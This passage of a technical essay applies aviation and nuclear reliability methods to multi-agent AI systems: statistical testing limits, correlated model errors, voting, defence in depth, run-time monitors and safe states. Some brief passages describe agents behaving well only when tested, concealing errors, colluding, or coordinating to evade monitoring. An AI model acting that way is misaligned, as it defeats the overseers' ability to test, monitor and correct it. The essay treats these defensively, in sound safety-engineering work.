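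### Why copies of an agent are not separate trials

Ten thousand identical agents in similar conditions provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent trials, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same inputs. Suppose a company runs 300 different tasks 100 times each and sees no failures. If the outcome depended only on the task, the repeats would add no evidence, so the company would have 300 independent trials instead of 30,000. Its upper bound on the failure rate would then be 1% instead of 0.01%.

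In practice agents vary somewhat between runs, so a cluster of them counts as more than one trial but fewer than the number of agents. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the size of the cluster and *r* is the correlation between its outcomes. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces 10,000 agents to about 99 effective trials. The formula is only a rough guide when there are no failures from which to measure the correlation.

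Testing is harder still when a hazard comes from a whole population of agents, such as a million household assistants switching on their water heaters at once. An hour of that population's operation counts as one hour of testing, not a million. The 34-year figure assumes 10,000 separate systems to test in parallel. If a hazard involves every agent on a grid, there is only one system to test, and three billion hours of testing would take about 340,000 years. Engineers can simulate many such populations, but they must then show that the simulated agents behave like the real ones.

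### The arguments of 1993

Two papers established these limits for ordinary software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. That is one failure in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see a failure.

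Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two possible alternatives to testing directly for a very low failure rate. Engineers can fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the trend implied that they would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Engineers can also combine several versions of a program, but to claim a very low failure rate they must know that the versions rarely fail together, and measuring that takes as long as testing for the low rate itself.

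Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and the system has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000, and the observer can be 95% confident that the system will run without failure for only about the next 53.

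They also found that debugging brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

Other evidence can raise confidence above what testing alone supports, but Littlewood and Strigini thought that confidence would usually still fall well short of what numerical safety targets require. For example, if a development method has produced *n* adequate systems out of *n*, an observer with no prior knowledge would put the chance that the next will be adequate at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or about 92% after ten successes.

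Littlewood and Strigini looked back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so doubts about whether the tests were realistic and their results correctly judged had become more important. They also denied setting a fixed limit for all software, since a reactor protection program of a few lines and an air traffic control network allow very different amounts of evidence.

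### Why aviation relies on process and design

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because nobody can list all the states, or impractical because there are too many. It therefore allows developers to rely on development assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and code. Engineers apply the billion-hour target to combinations of hardware failures, but do not try to prove that software meets it.

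Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected that aviation demanded a very low failure probability and, since nobody could prove it had been achieved, accepted another method that was not sufficient either. They found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least some cases, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

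The record of certified airborne software is a good answer to part of this criticism. Investigators have traced no commercial crash to such software departing from its requirements, although software that followed bad requirements contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. But certified airborne software has traceable requirements and readable code. Agents have neither, and learning assurance is too new to have a record of its own. Agent developers therefore face the same limit on testing as aircraft makers, but have much weaker evidence to supplement their tests.

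### How reliability falls along a chain

Agents usually need many steps to finish a task, and a small error rate per step compounds. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If five agents work in sequence and each performs 20 steps, the task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 20 steps with 99% reliability, an agent must succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time.

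If each step of a 20-step task is 99% reliable and the steps fail independently, about 82% of tasks will succeed. But the steps may not be independent. The success rate could be as high as 99% if the same difficult tasks cause all the failures, or as low as 80% if each failure falls on a different task. Dependence can therefore make a chain only slightly less reliable than the independent estimate. It matters far more for backups, which are useful only if they work when the main system fails. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) warns against multiplying the reliabilities of agents without evidence of independence, and cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

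The calculation also assumes that no one corrects a mistake. Agents can sometimes notice an error and try again, which improves the result, but a step that succeeds 99% of the time with clean input may do worse when the previous agent has left something out. Pan and colleagues also report that in some hierarchies of agents, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions even as the agents completed more tasks, so a company that measured only completed tasks would have seen an improvement.

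### What researchers have measured in agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to measure agents. They distinguish four dimensions of reliability:

- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, data arrives in another format or the user words a request differently.
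- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm results.

The team first released the work in February 2026 and later extended it to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench test. They repeated each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random.

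Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcome by calculating (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the proportion of successful runs, and averaging the results across tasks. Two agents with 80% average accuracy can score differently. One always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so it scores 1. The other succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so it scores 0.36 and has a 33% chance of completing a given task five times in a row. Only the first agent's users can learn which tasks to avoid giving it.

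Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and almost not at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently.

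Recent models did better on other measures. They judged their overall chances of success more accurately, although on GAIA they were no better at telling which answers were wrong. They also broke fewer rules. Most violations caused little or moderate harm, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

These results come from two tests, each using one agent design, and a language model judged the violations. Such work is also hard to mark correctly. The customer-service test originally had 50 airline tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 because other researchers had found errors in them, including wrong answer keys.

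The remaining 26 tasks give 130 ordinary runs per model. Even if an agent had broken no rules in those runs, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be 2.3%, or roughly 11% if repeating a task added no information. Such a test is useful for comparing agents and finding common faults, but it cannot show that an agent meets even the least strict of the FAA's targets.

### What a large record can establish

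Records from real use can establish much lower failure rates than laboratory tests can. In the United States, about one person dies for every 80 million miles of driving. By the 3/*n* rule, a driverless fleet that covered 240 million miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below that average. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the operator could compare injury rates much sooner.

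The comparison would hold only for similar roads, weather and software. It would also provide little evidence about failures that could affect every car at once, such as a faulty update, because the fleet may have received only a few dozen updates over all those miles.

Even simple counts can mislead if the analysis assumes that events are independent. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 reports from California, covering December 2017 to November 2019, of test cars leaving self-driving mode. For cars run by Waymo, a robotaxi company, they could not distinguish the trend in the rate per mile from no change after allowing for monthly counts that varied about twice as much as independent events would. Without that allowance, the rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month.

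They could do this analysis because the companies had recorded mileage. Most reports of failures by AI agents describe what went wrong but not how many tasks succeeded, so Pan and colleagues use them to study causes and do not calculate failure rates.

A company whose agents handle a million customer requests a day gets 30,000 trials in less than an hour. If it records the failures, it can soon find out whether its agents meet a target of one in 10,000. Learning from live use is reasonable when a mistake does little harm and staff can reverse it. With agents that balance a power grid, however, the public would bear the risk while the operator collected the evidence.

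### Event trees for groups of agents

Probabilistic risk assessment might reduce the testing needed by breaking a rare accident into more common events. Suppose the courier's agent in the hospital example postpones a delivery too long once in 1,000 orders. The hospital's agent then fails to warn the pharmacist 1 time in 100, and the pharmacist cannot borrow medicine in time 1 time in 20. This sequence would cause the hospital to run out once in two million orders.

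The companies would need six million orders without a shortage to show this directly, but perhaps only a few thousand trials to establish the three separate figures. However, they must test the hospital's agent in cases where the courier's agent has already made its mistake. If both agents run on the same model and misread the same message, the warning might fail half the time. The shortage would then occur once in 40,000 orders, or 50 times as often.

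This approach could work for a narrow team, because its managers can list the main ways a delivery can go wrong and create each one in a test. But nobody can list the initiating events for the wholesaler's money-making agents, so an assessment would leave out an unknown share of the risk and produce a total that looked more precise than it was.

Some researchers borrow only the arithmetic of safety engineering. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They weight low-severity violations at 0.25 and high-severity ones at 1, so the worst kind counts only four times as much as the mildest. The FAA, by comparison, requires catastrophic failures to be about a million times rarer than minor ones. The NRC prefers to keep probability and consequence separate, because multiplying them can make a frequent nuisance look the same as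 a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because they recognise the danger of averaging.

### Failures with no base rate

A more serious objection is that some failures have no past record from which to estimate how often they occur. Reactor analysts know how often pumps fail because operators have run thousands of them. Nobody has comparable records for agents that conceal an error from their supervisors or collude with a competitor's agents. If such a failure has never happened in 1,000 trials, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its frequency, but only if the trials resemble the situations in which it would happen.

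Strategic behaviour can make tests unrepresentative of service. A pump works the same way whether or not an engineer is testing it, but an agent that could recognise a test might behave well only until it was in service. Trials without failures would then not show how it behaves in use. Attackers cause a similar problem because they look for inputs that testers missed and repeat whatever works. A failure that occurs on one message in a billion could become frequent once an attacker finds that message.

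Analysts could ask experts to estimate the missing probabilities. These estimates may help a company decide which hazards to study first, but they are weak evidence that a system meets a target, because no one can check them against outcomes.

Engineers can also assume that a failure will happen and measure what follows. The FAA requires aircraft makers to assume that any single component can fail, however unlikely that is. The NRC calculates the probability of core damage given that a particular incident has occurred, and uses it to decide how large an inspection team to send. Similarly, a grid operator could instruct an agent to send dangerous commands in a simulator and count how many get through, without needing to know how often agents send such commands without being told to.

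If 3,000 varied attempts all failed, the operator could claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 commands of that kind would get through. The claim would cover only attempts like those tested, so a more capable agent, or several agents working together, might succeed more often.

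## Independent checks, layers of protection and safe states

When engineers cannot show that a component rarely fails, they can add other components to catch its failures. A grid operator might have three agents vote on every command and have ordinary software block any command that would overload a line. These safeguards help only if they still work when the agent that proposed the command is wrong.

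### Redundancy and common causes

Redundancy means having more components than a task needs, so the task still gets done if one fails. Redundancy works best when failures are independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) calls two failures independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several components. The paper mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

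Nuclear regulators apply a single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one of its components fails. Many reactors have four sets of sensors and shut down when any two signal danger. If one set is out for repair and a second fails, the remaining two can still shut the reactor down.

Four sets offer much less protection if they all run the same faulty program. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) identifies such shared software faults as the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls. The established defence is diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways.

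Engineers often estimate the effect of common causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables every copy at once, and that the rest are independent. In the earlier example of two diesel generators, each failed to start 2 times in 100, and common causes stopped both 6 times in 10,000, so β was 3%. Even so, common causes accounted for more than half of the cases where both failed.

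Suppose three agents vote on whether a command is safe, and each is wrong with probability *p* = 5%. If their errors are independent, the probability of a wrong majority is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.7%

If a fifth of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, all three are wrong together β*p* = 1% of the time. Each is also wrong independently with probability *q* = (1 − β)*p* = 4%. The majority is then wrong with probability

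β*p* + 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ ≈ 1% + 0.5% = 1.5%

| Voters | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, a fifth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Neither extra voters nor a stricter voting rule can bring the rate below 1%, because all the agents make the shared errors. If the operator carries out a command only when all three agents approve it, independent errors would let a dangerous command through once in 8,000 times, but the shared cause raises that to about once in 100.

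The result therefore depends mostly on β, and for very rare failures β is as hard to measure as the failure rate itself. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) also finds the other arguments for assuming independence too weak.

### Separately written programs

In the 1980s, many engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them to work alone. Twenty-seven of their programs passed a 200-case acceptance test.

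Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random cases and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. In two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

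The shared failures occurred across universities, so a common teacher could not explain them. Some programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when numbers have limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

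Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence suggests, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the technique attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the acceptance test. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together in 429, whereas about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them,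 which is sometimes a different circle.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, while a group of three failed on 131. But 68% of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 cases each, with none failing on more than 419. Voting removed the mistakes of individual programs, including one that failed more than 10,000 times, but it could not correct the geometrical mistake when two of the three programs shared it.

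### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers often use models from different companies to check one another, hoping they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points after allowing for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

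Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. On a mixed set of questions, it was 0.53 for models from the same maker and 0.46 for models from different makers. Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 makers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced a right answer to those problems. With only 17 such failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. Chen's main point is that correlations between pairs of models do not show how often a whole group fails together. A standard model fitted to the pairs predicted that all the models would fail together on about 2% of the problems.

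Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept one is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

One study tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. The correlation between paired models was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. Both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims in mixed-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

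Diversity might help more if the checkers were more accurate. If each were wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives a shared error rate of 2.0% at a correlation of 0.36 and 1.5% at 0.26. This is a useful reduction, but 1.5% is still six times the 0.25% rate for independent checkers.

When errors are rare, β in the beta-factor model is close to the correlation between two components' failures. The correlations measured here range from 0.26 to 0.53, so a β of 0.2, meaning that a fifth of errors are shared, looks optimistic for language models. If β is 0.4, three agents that are each wrong 5% of the time would reach a wrong majority about 2.3% of the time.

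A panel of models can provide far fewer independent checks than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, by the formula for correlated trials in the discussion of testing. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous sentences on which people also disagreed, but Kohli found that the difficulty of the sentence pairs explained only a small part of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

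In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%. At least one model had the right answer to 98% of the questions, but models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Users don't always know in advance which model will be best, so a vote can still protect them from picking a bad one, but it is much weaker as evidence that an answer is safe to act on.

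Programs written by language models often fail on the same inputs, and this overlap seems to increase in unusual conditions, which matter greatly for safety. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested code from 12 models on 224 programming problems. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, rising to 72% on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Voting among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. Asking a model to write in an unconventional way made little difference, so giving copies of one model different instructions is a poor substitute for using different models.

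### When voting works

Some errors are close to random, and voting removes them effectively. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how a small OpenAI model solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The system sampled answers for each move until one was three votes ahead. It also discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these could be signs of faulty reasoning.

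If each reply is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and only one wrong answer is possible, the wrong answer reaches a three-vote lead first about once in a million moves. That leaves a two-in-three chance of a mistake somewhere in the puzzle. Requiring a four-vote lead cuts that chance to about 1%. But if the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one on even a single move, extra votes make failure more certain.

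Each move in the puzzle has one right answer, which depends only on the current position. Developers could use the same method for small, well-defined steps in an agent's work, such as copying a delivery time into a form. It would help little with decisions where the model consistently makes the same mistake.

Voters must also answer separately. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open-weight models answer a question, then showed them answers from six simulated peers and let them answer again. The models abandoned 16% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 63% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous right answers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 33% to 52%. Answering first on their own did not stop the models from changing their answers, so a voting system has to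 count only the first answers.

The size of the effect varies a lot between models and experiments. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found that 12 open-weight models adopted their peers' unanimous wrong answer only 13% of the time, and 7% when asked to reason step by step. Without step-by-step reasoning, the rate rose to 17% when an irrelevant label said the peers belonged to the model's own group, and fell to 8% when it said they belonged to another. Adding one peer who gave the right answer, which greatly reduces conformity in people, did not reliably reduce it in the models. When that peer came from the other group, the rate at which models adopted their own group's wrong answer rose to 21%.

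### Agents that act together

Unlike pumps, which can fail together but can't cooperate, agents can exchange messages and adjust to what other agents do, so a checking agent might help the agent it is supposed to check. The failures that concern Reid and colleagues include agents coordinating to evade monitoring. There is some evidence of unplanned cooperation outside the laboratory. Soffer and colleagues note that investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, reported that agents had collaborated spontaneously.

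The beta-factor model does not cover coordination between agents, because it treats β as a fixed property that engineers can estimate from past failures. If agents coordinate, the chance that the checker fails depends on what the other agent is trying to do. Two agents might make different mistakes on ordinary tasks, giving a low β, and still fail together whenever they had a reason to cooperate.

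A cautious designer would therefore treat all the agents that share a model or can exchange messages as one component when applying the single-failure criterion. The designer would assume that this component fails in the worst credible way and check what protection remains. At least one safeguard would have to be something the agents cannot persuade or alter, such as a fixed limit in the bank's software or a valve with its own temperature sensor.

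### Five levels of defence in depth

Nuclear engineers rely on more than one safeguard of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels of defence, each meant to deal with problems the previous level fails to stop. The table applies these levels to the agents that deliver medicine to a hospital.

| Level | In a nuclear plant | For the delivery agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent abnormal operation | Sound design, wide margins and careful construction | Narrow roles, forms with required fields, and orders placed early |
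| 2. Detect and correct abnormal operation | Control systems bring the plant back within its limits | Software checks stock, temperatures and arrival times, and rejects unsafe commands |
| 3. Control accidents the designers planned for | Automatic shutdown and emergency cooling | The agents lose control, and a simple program sends deliveries on a fixed schedule |
| 4. Limit severe accidents | Staff protect the containment building and find other ways to cool the fuel | Staff arrange urgent deliveries by telephone and use reserve stock |
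| 5. Limit harm to the public | Evacuation and other emergency measures | Doctors use substitute medicines, and ambulances take patients elsewhere |

If an AI company trains its agents to behave well, tests them, and has another model read their messages, it has covered only the first two levels. Training and testing both belong to level 1, since they aim to make errors less likely. The second model belongs to level 2, but gives limited protection if it shares the agents' blind spots. None of these measures keeps deliveries going once the agents have failed.

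The levels also need to be independent. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then flooded equipment that several kinds of cooling depended on. In the hospital, the software at level 2 and the fixed schedule at level 3 might both use the pharmacy's electronic stock count. If that count is too high, neither will respond to the shortage. A weekly count by hand, or a scale under the shelf, would give one level its own source of information.

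### A complex controller under a simple monitor

A design called run-time assurance combines levels 2 and 3. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the system in normal conditions. A simpler run-time monitor, which engineers can verify, tracks how close the system is to an unsafe boundary. If the system gets too close, the monitor switches control to a fallback that engineers have also verified. Grosvenor and colleagues describe how this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, has spread to aircraft and spacecraft.

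In the hospital, the agents are the complex controller. The monitor could be a short program that calculates how long the medicine will last, and the fallback could be another program that books a van by fixed rules. If both work, the pharmacy stays supplied whatever the agents do, so engineers do not have to explain the agents' behaviour.

Like an event tree, this reduces the testing needed. Suppose the agents let stock fall to the danger point once in 100 orders, and the monitor and fallback fail once in 10,000 such cases. The pharmacy would then run out once in a million orders. The companies could test the monitor and fallback with about 30,000 simulated cases of low stock, instead of waiting for three million orders without a shortage.

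Grosvenor and colleagues go further and argue that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions, though the models can help people express what they want and review evidence. In the system they built, learned models propose actions, fixed rules check them, and the system bases decisions on validated physical calculations. They report that this design was the most accurate of five methods at predicting collision risk in orbit, so the checks did not reduce accuracy. However, they were describing their own company's product. Orbits also follow well-understood physics, while nobody has an equally trustworthy way to calculate whether a contract negotiation is going well.

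Run-time assurance works only if the monitor can measure how close the system is to danger, there is enough time to act, and the fallback can reach a safe state. Any of these conditions can fail in a group of agents.

### Measuring the boundary

A monitor can easily measure temperature, stock or electrical load, but not honesty or fair competition. In a group of agents, it must also measure something that reflects their combined effect. If a million household assistants switch on their water heaters together, the total demand could overload the power grid, but a monitor in each home would show only one heater working normally. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls everywhere on the grid. Each heater can therefore measure the frequency at its own socket and switch off if it drops too far, without communicating with other homes.

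The fallback then needs the same care as the original action. If all the heaters switch back on as soon as the frequency recovers, they will cause another drop. A random delay, like the one British rules require for car chargers, would spread out the restarts. Even a correct monitor can create a common-cause failure if a million copies respond the same way at the same moment.

Few multi-agent systems have a single measurement as informative as frequency is for a power grid. In the Flash Crash of 2010, for example, a monitor based on trading volume would have failed in the same way as the mutual fund's selling program, because high volume did not mean that the market was liquid.

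### Time to act

A monitor must intervene early enough for the fallback to succeed. Even if the system approaches the boundary at the fastest credible rate, there must be enough time to detect the problem, switch over and complete the fallback before the system reaches it.

Suppose the hospital's monitor checks the stock every half hour, and an emergency van takes at most 5 hours. The monitor must act while at least 5.5 hours' supply is left. If a major accident could double the rate of use, it must act while at least 11 hours' supply at the normal rate is left. But if the hospital's agent orders at 16 hours' supply and a normal delivery takes 7 hours, stock falls to 9 hours' supply before the medicine arrives, so the monitor would call an emergency van for almost every order. To avoid this, the hospital could have its agent order at 20 hours' supply, which leaves 13 hours' supply when a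 normal delivery arrives.

Other actions leave no time for a fallback to work. Once an agent has emailed a patient's records to a stranger or released a spoiled medicine for use, a fallback cannot undo it, so the monitor has to check such commands before they take effect.

People are often the fallback, especially in aviation. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) notes that aviation's current approach relies on handing control from an automated function to a human, such as a pilot. The paper considers aircraft with smaller crews, in which automation would have to handle some of the problems now passed to people.

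With many agents, human supervisors can run out of time even when each decision is easy. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 10 important actions an hour, and a person needs a minute to review one. Reviewing them all would take 167 people. If software flags only 1% of the actions, two people can manage. But if a shared error causes the software to flag 20%, the work takes 34 people. Reid and colleagues list this saturation of oversight among the system-level failures they examine. It is most likely during a common-cause failure, when supervision matters most, so the system needs an automatic response for when the queue gets too long, and the worst response would be to approve whatever is left in it.

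### When stopping is harmful

Many machines are safe when they stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and all signals turn red if the programs disagree. Markets can also pause trading, as happened briefly during the Flash Crash.

An aircraft cannot stop in the air. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. This was safe because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. Shutting down a reactor does not make it safe by itself, because the fuel continues to give off heat. Its safe state also includes working pumps, a supply of water and people to look after them.

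Hospital logistics is more like the reactor. Suppose agents schedule 400 daily deliveries, including medicines, blood and sterile instruments, to a large hospital. If a monitor detects that the agents are sending boxes to the wrong departments and stops all of them, the wrong deliveries end, but nobody orders more blood, medicines get warm in waiting vans, and surgeons run out of instruments. Within a day, stopping the agents could do more harm than their original mistake.

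The companies could define a safe state in which essential deliveries continue under simple rules. In that state, vans already on the road would finish their trips, and a fixed program would repeat last week's standing orders. No agent could choose a new supplier or change a route, and a pharmacist would check each box before use. If staff could arrange only 100 deliveries a day by telephone, doctors would have to decide beforehand which 100 matter most.

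The three companies must design this state together, because what is safe for one may endanger another. For example, the courier might consider its vans safest when parked, but the hospital needs them to arrive. The companies must also plan for missing messages. If the hospital's agent stops sending orders, the wholesaler's agent could conclude that the hospital needs nothing and release the hospital's medicine to another customer. The contract should therefore state that the wholesaler sends the standing order when messages stop.

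The fallback must also work without the agents' help. It needs its own access to orders, stock records and telephone numbers, and staff must be able to remove the agents' permissions without asking an agent to do it. Otherwise the fault that made the fallback necessary could also prevent it from starting.

A fallback can weaken over time even if nobody changes it. After agents have arranged every delivery for two years, staff may no longer remember how to do it, or the hospital may have cut their jobs. Regular drills would show how many deliveries people can still handle. The hospital can also keep more stock, though this adds storage and waste costs. Stopping the agents starts an emergency if the hospital has only 12 hours' supply, but three days' supply gives staff time to find the fault. Stopping then becomes a safe state for most medicines, though not for blood products that last only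 a few days.

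## Agents of different makers in a shared environment

The hospital, the wholesaler and the courier can plan a safe state together because they know one another and have a contract. Makers of agents often don't know one another and have no contract. Each maker tests its own product, perhaps gets it approved, and then sells it to people who also use agents it was never tested with. An airline's sales agent may work safely with every agent in its tests and still fail with one released last week.

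In engineering, composition means combining parts into a whole. Safety does not compose as easily as a property like weight, which for an aircraft is just the sum of the weights of its parts. A pharmacy could run out of medicine even if its courier's vans always arrived on time. Separate approvals of the parts support a conclusion about the whole only if they record what each part needs from the others.

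### Contracts between agents

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component will do (the guarantee) and what it relies on from other components and the environment (the assumption). The guarantee applies only if the assumption is true.

The delivery agents could have these contracts:

- The hospital's agent orders while at least 16 hours' supply is left and fills in every field of the order, assuming that the stock count is right.
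- The wholesaler's agent releases the medicine within 6 hours, assuming that the order is complete.
- The courier's agent gets the medicine to the pharmacy within 8 hours of its release, assuming that the roads are open.

To combine the contracts, engineers match each agent's assumptions to other agents' guarantees. For example, the wholesaler assumes that orders are complete, and the hospital guarantees this. No agent can guarantee open roads or a correct stock count, so these become assumptions of the whole group. Engineers then check that the guarantees together meet the system's requirement. Release and delivery take at most 14 hours, so the pharmacy will not run out if it uses the medicine at the expected rate.

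The check works only if the companies use words the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that even in a fixed message format, a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to the two companies. If the courier counts a box as delivered when it reaches the loading dock, the 8 hours may end long before the pharmacy has the medicine.

Contracts can also be circular. Suppose a seller's agent promises to ship once the buyer has paid, and the buyer's agent promises to pay once the seller has shipped. Both can keep their contracts forever without either one acting. Engineers partly avoid this by requiring each agent to keep its guarantee at the next step if the others have kept theirs so far. This is enough to show that nothing forbidden happens, but not that the goods ever arrive.

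### Adding up small failure rates

No one can show that an agent built on a language model always keeps its contract, so the contract has to allow for a failure rate. Suppose that, as long as the other agents have kept their contracts, agent *i* breaks its own in at most a fraction ε*ᵢ* of episodes, where an episode is one delivery or one negotiation. Whenever something goes wrong, at least one agent must have broken its contract while the others were still keeping theirs. The probability of any breach is therefore at most the sum of the separate rates:

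P(any contract broken) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₙ*

If 50 agents each break their contract in at most 0.1% of episodes, the chance that at least one breaks its contract in a given episode is at most 5%, however the failures are related. The limit falls to about 4.9% if the failures are independent, and to 0.1% if all the agents always fail together. But in that last case all 50 fail at once, which could do far more damage.

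The limit becomes useless as the group grows, and for 1,000 such agents it is 100%. To keep the limit for 50 agents at 0.1%, each agent would have to fail at most once in 50,000 episodes, and its maker would need about 150,000 trials without a failure to show this.

The sum also gives no limit on what happens after the first breach. Once one agent breaks its contract, other agents' assumptions may be false, in which case their guarantees no longer apply. Designers therefore need a second set of promises for use after a breach, such as the wholesaler's promise to send the standing order when messages stop.

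### A proposal for layered contracts

In their May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose contracts of this kind for language-model agents. They argue that no single safeguard can be enough, because the information needed to judge an action arrives at different times. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and leave them alone during rest periods.

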